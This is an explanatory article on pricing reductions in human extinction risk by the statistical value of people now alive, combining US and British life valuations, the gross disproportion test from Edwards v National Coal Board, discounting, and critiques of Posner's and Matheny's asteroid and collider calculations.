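# Valuing the reduction of extinction risk by the lives of people now alive

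## Statistical lives and the gross disproportion test

Extinction risk is the probability that every human being dies in a given period. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to decide how much a society should spend to lower it. Many rely on the interests of future generations. Extinction would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow, so even a tiny reduction in its probability looks enormously valuable. A more modest calculation, present-generation accounting, counts only benefits to people now alive. It values their safety at the monetary figures governments already apply to safety measures such as crash barriers and factory guards. Recent authors have used it mainly to judge safeguards on frontier AI (the most capable AI systems), though the arithmetic would be the same for a pandemic or an asteroid.

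The calculation takes its price from the value of a statistical life (VSL), an economic measure of what people will give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. British safety law adds the gross disproportion test, under which someone who creates a risk may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. They must therefore sometimes pay for measures that cost more than the benefit is worth. Both tools were developed for ordinary dangers such as car crashes and rock falls, and officials were still arguing over both in 2026.

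### A price for small risks

The VSL is the total that many people would together pay for small risk reductions that prevent one death on average. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay up to $1,420 to be rid of it. If nobody acts, one of them will die on average, and no one can tell which. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,420, or $14.2 million, to prevent that one expected death. Dividing one person's willingness to pay (the most that person would give up for the benefit) by the risk it removes gives the same answer:

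VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million

The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) stresses that the value of a statistical life (VSL), despite its name, is a value placed on reductions in risk and not on "life as such". Nobody in the example has agreed to die for $14.2 million. A person facing certain death might give up everything they own to survive, and a government may spend far more than the VSL to rescue a trapped miner named in the news. The VSL also doesn't measure a victim's earnings. Analysts used lost earnings in the 1960s and 1970s, but the method fell out of favour because people value the lives of their family and friends for reasons that have little to do with pay.

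The division works only for small risks. The Department assumes that a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $2,000 to avoid twice that risk. It accepts that this proportionality no longer holds once the payment is a substantial part of a year's income. This limit matters a good deal when a danger threatens everyone at once.

### Wages and surveys

Nobody sells a small reduction in the risk of death on its own, so economists have to infer the price. Most of the American evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, workers who take it accept $1,000 for that risk, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to isolate the effect of danger on pay.

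The inference fails if workers misjudge the risks they run. A worker who thinks a dangerous job is safe will not ask for extra pay, and the economist will conclude that workers place little value on safety. Better data have removed some other sources of error. American researchers now have a complete count of deaths at work, with the industry and occupation of each victim. Some of them also follow the same worker from one job to the next, so that the trade-off between pay and risk reflects one person's preferences and not a difference between two people.

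The official value of a statistical life depends heavily on which studies officials include. For its 2013 guidance, the Department of Transportation found fifteen wage studies that used the count of workplace deaths, and kept nine. It dropped two of the other six because it judged their estimates, $21.65 million and $36.17 million in 2012 dollars, implausibly high. The nine averaged $9.14 million. Including the two high estimates would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. In 2008, working mainly from reviews of older research, the Department had set the value at $5.8 million, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase since then.

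Surveys are the main alternative. The researcher describes a hypothetical risk and asks what people would pay to reduce it. Unlike a labour market, a survey lets the researcher state the risk exactly and change one thing at a time. One weakness is that respondents do not have to pay what they offer. The Department also notes that answers often fail to rise in proportion to the risk. If people offer about the same sum to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk as to remove a 5-in-10,000 risk, the VSL from the second question is about a fifth of the VSL from the first.

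Some British researchers have asked people to trade one risk against another rather than against money. The Newcastle Study, which its researchers explain in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, used this "risk-risk" method. Someone who is indifferent between removing a two-in-a-million chance of dying in a car crash and a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a fire evidently values preventing a death by fire twice as much. The method yields only ratios, so researchers still need a money value for at least one cause of death.

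### What governments use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current American figure as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department keeps the page up to date, using its 2013 method and raising the figure each year for growth in prices and real incomes, from $9.1 million in 2012.

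British officials use the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for the same purpose. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates that a fatal injury costs society £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is "human cost", a monetary estimate of the loss of life itself. The other £570,000 is the financial cost of lost output, insurance, health care and administration.

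At about $1.30 to the pound, the HSE figure is roughly $2.9 million, so the American value is nearly five times as large. Richer people pay more for safety, but output per head in the United States is well under twice the British level. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to income, income would explain only a modest part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from method, since the American figure is based on wage studies and British safety values are based on surveys. Americans are unlikely to care five times as much about staying alive as Britons do, which suggests that either figure, and any total based on it, could be wrong by a large factor.

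Both governments apply one value to everybody. The Department of Transportation makes no adjustment for age, income or type of accident, even though the evidence comes from workers and the Department applies the value to infants and pensioners too. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a VSL of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. On 24 February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and returned to a single value for all ages, giving its reasons in the Federal Register (2026). The doubling rested on four surveys, some of them of parents in specific places such as Milan and Orlando, and none of them concerned consumer products. It also meant that the value of a young person's safety halved when they turned 18. The Commission worried that courts would strike down rules that relied on the guidance, and that the doubling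 gave the appearance of inflating benefits. It found the evidence too weak to base rules on, but did not settle whether parents would pay more to protect a child.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a larger change in January 2026, when it stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) announced this in its economic analysis of a rule for gas turbines. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially when analysts multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. Until it has enough confidence in the modelling to return to money values, it will compare costs in dollars with emissions in tons. For the turbine rule, it calculated a net saving to industry of between $33.8 million and $87.0 million and described the health effects in words.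 When it proposed the rule in 2024, it had put the health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, replied to critics that it still considers lives saved when it sets limits, as Irfan reported for Vox.

In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), two economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, answer the agency point by point. They write that EPA analysts had published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside their central estimates for decades. They add that costs are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis covers cost uncertainty in a few lines and still states costs in dollars. On the VSL, they cite a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared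 277 studies from 49 countries.

Hubbell and Krupnick have the stronger argument about consistency. An agency that distrusts uncertain numbers should distrust them for both costs and benefits. But the EPA's complaint is less about the VSL than the headlines suggested. "Mortality valuation" appears once in its list of uncertainties, and most of its case concerns how many deaths a given cut in pollution prevents. That sort of doubt applies far more to extinction, because researchers have nothing like the decades of health data available for air pollution.

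### Discounting

Safety measures tend to cost money now and save lives later. To compare sums in different years, analysts discount them, shrinking each future cost or benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. The percentage chosen can greatly change the result. In the EPA's turbine analysis, efficient turbines save fuel over a thirty-year life, and the present value of the net saving is at least $53.2 million at a rate of 3% but may be as low as $21.5 million at 7%.

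The British Treasury recommends 3.5%. HSE, in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, applies that rate to costs but arrives at an effective rate of 1.5% for safety benefits. Its reasoning is that people value safety more as they grow richer. If real income per head grows by about 2% a year, the VPF grows by 2% a year as well, and this offsets most of the 3.5%:

3.5% discount rate − 2% growth in the VPF = 1.5% effective rate

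Under this rule, preventing a death twenty years from now is worth about 74% of preventing one today, or £1.68 million at the current HSE figure. Discounting at the full 3.5% would reduce this to 50%, or £1.14 million. HSE uses even lower rates for effects more than thirty years away, and notes that the 1.5% rate would change if the growth forecast changed. The adjustment is small for a danger that might arrive within ten years, since a benefit ten years away keeps about 86% of its value. Valuations that count only people now alive therefore depend much less on the discount rate than arguments about the distant future do.

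### A death at Marine Colliery

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure passes if its benefits exceed its costs. British safety law is stricter. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually speak of reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and treat the two phrases as equivalent.

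The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The side was hard fireclay without timber supports, and a fossilised tree inside it had left a slippery surface that did not bind to the surrounding rock. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless it was not reasonably practicable to do so.

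The Court of Appeal interpreted that exception in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. Pipeline engineers still quote this remark, for instance in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide from UKOPA, the association of British onshore pipeline operators.

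The judgment puts the burden of proof on whoever is responsible for the risk. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells its new staff to presume that an employer will adopt a safety measure unless the employer can show why it should not. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As deliberately easy examples, HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

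### How much is gross?

Between those extremes analysts often use a disproportion factor, the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses the idea as an inequality. An employer may reject a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the special case in which the factor is 1.

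The best-known factors go back to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, traces them to John Locke, a former head of HSE. Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. At HSE's current figure, a measure that prevents one expected death could then cost up to £6.8 million if it protects workers. If it protects the public, it could cost up to £4.5 million at low risk and £22.6 million at high risk. HSE's nuclear safety staff adopted these factors as a starting point, and its staff for other major hazards use similar ones.

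HSE's explosion example shows how the factor interacts with probability. If the explosion is otherwise certain to happen, preventing it saves 150 lives, worth about £340 million in all, which far exceeds the measure's £1 million cost. If the explosion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and the measure removes this chance completely, the benefit is about £340,000 and the cost is 2.9 times as large. An ordinary analysis would reject the measure, while a factor of 3 would narrowly require it and a factor of 10 would easily require it. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the cost is 29 times the benefit, and none of Locke's factors would require the measure. (A full analysis would add damage to property and the cost of the clean-up, which raise the benefit.) The number of people in danger is the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the probability, which engineers may know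 only roughly.

HSE treats these factors only as rules of thumb. It has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account, and inspectors judge case by case. HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole basis for the decision. An employer cannot use one to justify doing less than established good practice requires, and should vary the main assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes, especially when the analysis is meant to show that a further measure is unnecessary. Cost-benefit analysis matters most where good practice has not yet been established, as with a new technology whose failure could be serious.

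Regulators have also settled some of what counts as a sacrifice and what counts as a benefit. ONR lets an operator count lost profit as part of the sacrifice, for example the income a power station forgoes while it shuts down to fit new equipment. But ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford a measure when judging whether it is reasonably practicable. If a measure shifts risk on to other people, HSE tells inspectors in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* to offset the added risk against the benefits. ONR also expects operators to protect future generations as effectively as the present one, so an account limited to people now alive counts fewer benefits than British nuclear regulators do.

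In 2011 a judge of the UK Supreme Court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. On this view, the statute requires only that the employer do all that was reasonably practicable, and doesn't mention gross disproportion. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing the test with one of plain proportionality. The UK government instead promised, in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with a consultation by the summer and final changes before the end of the year. The government also complained there of excessive caution in the nuclear sector, so the definition may well limit the use of large factors. *Edwards* would still govern other industries.

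### Everyone in place of 150

Joining the two tools takes one more step. In the explosion example, the benefit was the number of people in danger, multiplied by the fall in their risk of death and by the value of preventing a fatality. For a safeguard against extinction, the number of people in danger is everyone alive. Someone who applied the British test to such a safeguard could refuse it only if

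cost > disproportion factor × world population × fall in extinction risk × VSL

With eight billion people in the second term, even a very small fall in risk produces a benefit in the billions. That benefit is then multiplied by the disproportion factor, which should be high by the court's reasoning in *Edwards*, because no risk is greater than extinction. Locke had in mind one power station, with its workers and neighbours. A safeguard against the death of everyone would have to cost far more before its developer could call the cost grossly disproportionate.

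## The value of everyone alive, per unit of extinction risk

Leaving the disproportion factor aside, the benefit of a safeguard against extinction is the product of three numbers:

benefit = fall in extinction probability × number of people alive × value per life

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, it prevents 8,300 deaths on average. At the US figure of $14.2 million per life, that is worth about $118 billion. The one in a million is the total reduction over the time the safeguard works, so a safeguard that lowers the annual risk by one in ten million for ten years has about the same benefit, before discounting.

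The words "on average" matter more here than they do for a crash barrier, whose effect a road authority can check against casualty figures. The average of 8,300 deaths can't be checked this way, because extinction kills either everyone or no one, so that number will never appear in any year's statistics.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, described the same multiplication in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He argued that the result is very large even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

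If some people would survive the catastrophe, the analyst multiplies this value by the share who would die. If the benefit comes later, the analyst also multiplies by a discount factor. For example, a catastrophe ten years away might kill 5 billion people, or 60% of the population. At HSE's value per life and its effective discount rate of 1.5%, lowering the probability of that catastrophe by one in a million would be worth £18.8 billion × 0.60 × 0.86, or about £9.7 billion.

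The calculation depends on six premises:

1. People in every country count. A government that counts only its own citizens will get a much smaller total.
2. One official value per life is right for everybody, rich or poor, young or old.
3. The price that people put on small, separate risks still holds for a single event that would kill everyone together.
4. Somebody can estimate, at least roughly, how far the safeguard lowers the probability of extinction.
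5. The safeguard does no harm beyond its cost in money. A safeguard that held up a life-saving technology would break this premise.
6. People not yet born count for nothing.

Few people believe the last premise. It is included to make the result harder to dispute, because anyone who also values future lives will put the benefit higher. If one of the other premises is false, the benefit may be much smaller than the formula implies.

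### The world total

The United Nations projects a world population of 8,300,678,395 on 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the figure for that month at 8.2 billion. This difference matters little compared with the fivefold gap between the American and British values per life.

Multiplying 8.3 billion people by $14.2 million gives $118 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Using HSE's £2,264,000 instead gives £18.8 quadrillion. The table below converts these totals into years of world output, using the World Bank's figure of $118.35 trillion for 2025 (as shown on Meanwhile's *Globe*, a statistics site) and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

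| Fall in extinction risk | Deaths prevented on average | Benefit at the US value | In world output | Benefit at the HSE value | In world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 83 million | $1.18 quadrillion | 10 years | £188 trillion | 2.1 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | $11.8 trillion | 5 weeks | £1.88 trillion | 7.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | $118 billion | 8.7 hours | £18.8 billion | 1.8 hours |
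| 1 in a billion | 8.3 | $118 million | 31 seconds | £18.8 million | 6.5 seconds |

The full American total equals about 1,000 years of world output, and the British total about 206 years. Humanity couldn't pay either sum. They are best read as rates per unit of extinction risk, just as someone can drive at 100 km an hour without driving for an hour.

The rate stops being believable for large cuts in risk, as each person's share shows. At the US value, a cut of one in a million is worth $14.20 to each person alive, which most people in rich countries could easily afford. A cut of one in 10,000 is worth $1,420 each, about a tenth of average annual world output per head. A cut of a full percentage point is worth $142,000 each, nearly ten years of that output. The US Department of Transportation's assumption that value is proportional to the reduction in risk fails for a payment that large,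 so on a world average the top row of the table is well outside the range for which economists estimated the value.

A smaller problem with the HSE figure is that a quarter of it is financial cost, such as recruiting replacements and filing insurance claims. These costs would not arise after an extinction. Counting only the human cost of £1,694,000 per death reduces the world total to £14.1 quadrillion.

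### The break-even risk reduction

Analysts often know what a safeguard costs but have little idea how much risk it removes. They can then turn the formula round and ask how much risk it would have to remove to be worth the money. This is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in extinction risk at which benefit equals cost:

break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (number of people alive × value per life)

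A safeguard that costs $500 million is worth its cost at the US value if it reduces extinction risk by at least $500 million ÷ $118 quadrillion, or about 4.2 in a billion. A reduction of that size prevents 35 deaths on average. At HSE's lower value, the safeguard has to reduce the risk by about 20 in a billion. The gross disproportion test lowers the threshold. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer who used the US value could refuse the safeguard only if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.4 in a billion.

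These low thresholds are not evidence that the safeguard works. A $500 million programme that has no effect on extinction risk is a waste of money at any value per life. Nobody can measure a change of four in a billion, so a supporter of the programme has to explain how it would prevent a catastrophe and defend a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The break-even figure shows how far off that estimate could be. If the supporter thinks the programme removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the estimate could be more than 200 times too high and the programme would still break even at the US value per life.

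### Counting years instead of lives

The basic formula counts an 80-year-old and an eight-year-old the same. A variant counts the years of life that people now alive would lose. The essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates this for a world of 7.6 billion people. (On "person-affecting" views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody.) The essay subtracts the mean age, 38, from a world life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total.

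Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives life expectancy in 2026 as about 73.8 years. With 8.3 billion people and the same mean age, the total rises to about 297 billion life-years, and reducing extinction risk by one in a million saves about 297,000 of them on average. The essay also assumes a 1% extinction risk over the century, spread evenly, or one in 10,000 each year. At that rate, people now alive would lose about 30 million life-years on average from the first year's risk alone.

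The essay describes its subtraction as naive, and the resulting total is probably too low. Deaths at young ages lower life expectancy at birth, so people who have already reached 38 can expect to live beyond 73.8. The average also counts an 85-year-old as having a negative number of years left.

Whether any of this changes the total in dollars depends on the price of a life-year. Spreading $14.2 million over 35.8 years gives about $397,000 a year, and multiplying that by 297 billion life-years gives $118 quadrillion again. With a different price of $100,000 per life-year, a round number chosen for illustration, the total is $29.7 quadrillion, about a quarter of the original.

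The variant also makes timing more important. Under HSE's rules, preventing a death in twenty years is worth about 74% as much as preventing one today. A person of average age would lose 35.8 years if everyone died today and 15.8 if everyone died twenty years from now. Counted in life-years, preventing the later catastrophe is therefore worth 44% as much to that person, before any discounting.

### Posner's $600 trillion

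Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, made an early version of the calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book applies cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism. Posner also considered superintelligent machines, but set them aside because he thought they were decades away.

In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and called this "extremely conservative". The legal scholar Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, shows where the number comes from:

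6 billion deaths × 2 for future lives not lived × $50,000 per life = $600 trillion

Posner accounted for future people by doubling his estimate of the cost of extinction. Without the doubling, the cost is $300 trillion. The total for everyone alive today, at the current American value per life, is about 390 times as large. Most of the difference comes from the value per life, which is 284 times Posner's $50,000, and little comes from population growth.

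Posner accepted the usual value of a few million dollars for a life in a rich country. He got the $50,000 figure by dividing that value by 100, as he did whenever the probability of death was below one in a million. He argued that researchers had not studied such small risks and that people tend to ignore them. He also noted that willingness to pay stops being proportional to the risk when risks are large, and suggested that the same might happen when they are tiny.

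Parson finds none of this persuasive. At $5 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $5, so it is unsurprising that economists have not observed people paying to avoid it, and the lack of data is no reason to lower the value per life. People do ignore some small risks, but they tend to overestimate those they dread or cannot control. Standard models explain why the value per life changes for large risks, and they give a constant value once the risk is below about one in a thousand.

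The cut also has an absurd result. Posner considered a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year. Because that probability is above his threshold, he used $2 million per life and got a cost of $3 quadrillion. The death of a quarter of humanity therefore costs five times as much as the death of everyone. He doesn't seem to have applied the cut consistently either. Reason magazine describes a quicker calculation of his, in which an American who would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay about $3.50 a year for protection from asteroids, or about $1 billion a year nationally. That payment implies a risk of 1 in 2 million, and with the hundredfold cut the payment would be 3.5 cents.

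### Working backwards from spending

Posner used these totals mostly for what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided a government's annual spending on preventing a catastrophe by the catastrophe's expected cost if it happened, and treated the result as the annual probability implied by the spending. If scientists think the true probability is much higher, the government may be spending too little. In the chapter, the United States spends $2 billion a year on preventing a biological attack that could kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, with an allowance for other damage, such an attack would cost about $1 quadrillion. The implied probability is 1 in 500,000 a year, which seemed too low to Posner.

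Both numbers in the division can be disputed. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report on a talk Posner gave about the book, objects that the $2 billion leaves out intelligence work, military operations and most medical research, which also protect against an attack. Its guess at the full spending raises the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

Posner himself pointed out a deeper difficulty, that the size of a risk doesn't show how much to spend on reducing it. Suppose the $2 billion has already lowered the probability of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining risk still has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, but if no further measure would reduce it, spending another dollar is pointless. An analyst needs to know how much risk the next measure would remove, so the break-even calculation uses the fall in probability rather than the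 probability itself.

Parson connects Posner's method with a rule of American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that people who injure others should be liable for omitting a precaution if it would have cost less than the harm expected without it. In British terms, this is a disproportion factor of 1. Two years later, the Court of Appeal held the owner of Marine Colliery to a stricter standard.

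Posner also did the calculation for an activity that might add to the risk. Some physicists had worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Posner guessed that the collider's research was worth $250 million a year and that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 million a year. If the lives of everyone alive are valued at $600 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $60 million a year. By Parson's estimate, this cost turns the project's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

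The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. Using that probability and Posner's low value per life, Parson calculates that the risk costs only $10 million over the collider's life. At today's American value per life, everyone alive is worth a total of $118 quadrillion, so the same probability implies a cost of $236 million a year, nearly as much as Posner's guess at the benefit. Later theoretical work made the disaster look impossible, and if the probability is zero, the expected cost is also zero, whatever the value per life.

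### Matheny and the people not yet born

Jason Matheny, later the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also considered asteroids in a journal article, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). He mainly argued that preventing extinction is worth the value of all future human lives, but he also gave a version of the argument that almost leaves future people out. As quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), he wrote that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity expected to die out within a generation. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids, according to Posner's chapter.

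Matheny's range is plausible for asteroids of all sizes but looks much too high for extinction alone. At $5 million per life, it corresponds to an average of 3,200 to 6,400 deaths a year, which is within Parson's estimate of 1,000 to 10,000. But an asteroid ten kilometres across, large enough to kill most or all people, hits Earth only every 50 to 100 million years. With the 6 billion people in Posner's calculation, that averages 60 to 120 deaths a year, worth $300 million to $600 million. Most of the benefit in Matheny's range probably comes from stopping smaller asteroids that would leave survivors.

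Counting future people reverses that ranking. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only the death of everyone prevents all later generations from existing. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, call this the long-run argument and note that Matheny and others have used it. RealClearScience reports a calculation in which all present and future lives, at $50,000 each, are worth $150 quintillion. That implies 3 quadrillion people, 250,000 times as many as Posner counted, and would justify spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world's output. Present-generation accounting leaves out future people, so it treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of those alive when it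 happens. On Posner's figures, the two-kilometre asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity causes about 6,000 deaths a year on average, which then makes it 50 to 100 times as serious a threat as the asteroid that kills everyone.

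## Whose lives count, and at what price

Multiplying one official value by 8.3 billion people means deciding both whose safety a government should count and what price it should put on that safety. Ordinary safety rules seldom raise the first question, because a guard rail in Ohio protects hardly anyone abroad, but a safeguard against extinction protects everyone on Earth equally.

### Residents or everyone

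The United States has about 345 million residents. At $14.2 million each, their lives are valued at $4.9 quadrillion in total, so lowering extinction risk by one in a million is worth $4.9 billion to Americans alone. Britain has about 69.5 million residents, whose lives are valued at £157 trillion in total using HSE's figure, so the same reduction is worth £157 million to them.

Counting everyone in the world, rather than only a country's own people, multiplies the American benefit by 24 and the British benefit by 120. The factor is the world's population divided by the country's, so it is larger for smaller countries. For New Zealand, with about 5.3 million people, it is nearly 1,600. For most governments, the choice of whom to count matters far more than the fivefold gap between the American and British values per life.

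The usual argument for counting only residents is that they pay the taxes and elect the government. This argument is weaker when a country exposes foreigners to harm, for example by letting a domestic company run a dangerous experiment, than when it fails to help them by declining to pay for asteroid defence. Most people think the duty not to endanger others is stronger than the duty to rescue them. If a British regulator counted only residents, it would ignore more than 99% of the people whom a global catastrophe from a British laboratory would kill. The gross disproportion test applies to whoever creates a risk, so the case for counting foreigners is strongest where that test would apply.

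### What people in poorer countries would pay

People with less money will pay less for safety. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, someone with half the income has half the VSL. If it is higher, the VSL falls by a larger percentage than income.

Most poor countries have no reliable studies of their own, so analysts transfer a value from a richer country. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, use this formula:

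VSL in the poorer country = VSL in the richer country × (income in the poorer country ÷ income in the richer country)^elasticity

Robinson and her co-authors start from an American value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.4 million and an average income of $57,900. For a country with an average income of $5,000, an income elasticity of 1 gives a VSL of about $800,000, and an elasticity of 1.5 gives $240,000. At an income of $1,000, the two results are $160,000 and about $21,000. They prefer 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries, because poor people have to spend more of their income on urgent needs. They also set a floor of 20 times annual income, because they reason that an average adult's VSL should be no lower than the adult's expected remaining income.

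The evidence behind the 1.5 is thin. Robinson and colleagues found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which is now a low-income country, and they set aside 12 of the 27 estimates as implausibly high or low. Other reviews give lower elasticities. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, put the elasticity at about 1.0 for poorer countries and 0.55 for richer ones. Most of the estimates in *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of the 2025 review of VSL research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are at or slightly above 1, with signs of a higher elasticity in poorer countries.

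Two recent sources use an elasticity of 1 to estimate a global average VSL. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a project led from the World Health Organization, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) calculated a VSL for each of 182 countries and weighted the results by population. Their average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars, each of which buys as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, another chapter of the 2025 review, gives a global average of $2.7 million in 2022 prices.

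The table compares these averages with the official values. The last column shows how much a $500 million programme would have to lower extinction risk to break even, assuming that an international dollar equals a US dollar and, as before, that a pound equals $1.30.

| Whose lives, at what price | Value per life | Total | Benefit of a one-in-a-million cut | Break-even cut for $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
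| US residents, US value | $14.2 million | $4.9 quadrillion | $4.9 billion | 102 in a billion |
| UK residents, HSE value | £2.26 million | £157 trillion | £157 million | 2,450 in a billion |
| Everyone, US value | $14.2 million | $118 quadrillion | $118 billion | 4.2 in a billion |
| Everyone, HSE value | £2.26 million | £18.8 quadrillion | £18.8 billion | 20 in a billion |
| Everyone, income-adjusted, 2024 | Int$3.76 million | Int$31.2 quadrillion | Int$31.2 billion | 16 in a billion |
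| Everyone, income-adjusted, 2022 | $2.7 million | $22.4 quadrillion | $22.4 billion | 22 in a billion |

Pega and colleagues start from an American value of $13.4 million, and the OECD recommends $8.5 million for the United States. Their world averages are therefore 28% and 32% of their American values, respectively, so adjusting for income cuts the world total by about 70%. Applying HSE's British value to everyone gives about $24 quadrillion, which falls between the two income-adjusted totals, though only by coincidence.

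The adjusted totals are uncertain. With an elasticity of 1.5, a country with the world's average income would have a VSL of about $2 million instead of $3.76 million. The totals also depend on how income is measured. Robinson and colleagues report that India's income per head in 2015 was $6,060 when adjusted for local prices, but $1,600 at market exchange rates. With an elasticity of 1, that choice alone changes the Indian VSL almost fourfold.

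### One value for everyone

Many people find it repugnant to value lives differently by country. Using an elasticity of 1, the OECD derives a VSL of $19.2 million for Luxembourg and about $240,000 for Tanzania, so preventing one expected death in Luxembourg would be worth as much as preventing 80 in Tanzania. Little and MacLennan (2026), in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #3*, written for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, call this an "equity trap". A global funder who relied on such values would direct money away from the places where risks are highest and prevention may be cheapest. Little and MacLennan accept local values when a country compares its own costs and benefits. For choices between countries, they want a prevented death to have the same social value everywhere, and would adjust only items such as lost wages and public spending.

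Practice within countries supports using a single value, since the American and British governments each apply one value to rich and poor alike. Between countries, the values used mostly differ. The OECD recommends different values for different countries by default, but allows that a single value may suit a policy shared across the European Union or a problem that affects many countries, such as climate change.

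The argument against applying the American value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone is that it assumes poor people would pay more than they could. At $14.2 million per life, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420. Income per head in Malawi was $1,120 in 2015, even after adjustment for local prices. A Malawian who had to choose would spend most of that money on food, shelter or medicine, so using the American figure overrides the preferences the VSL is supposed to measure.

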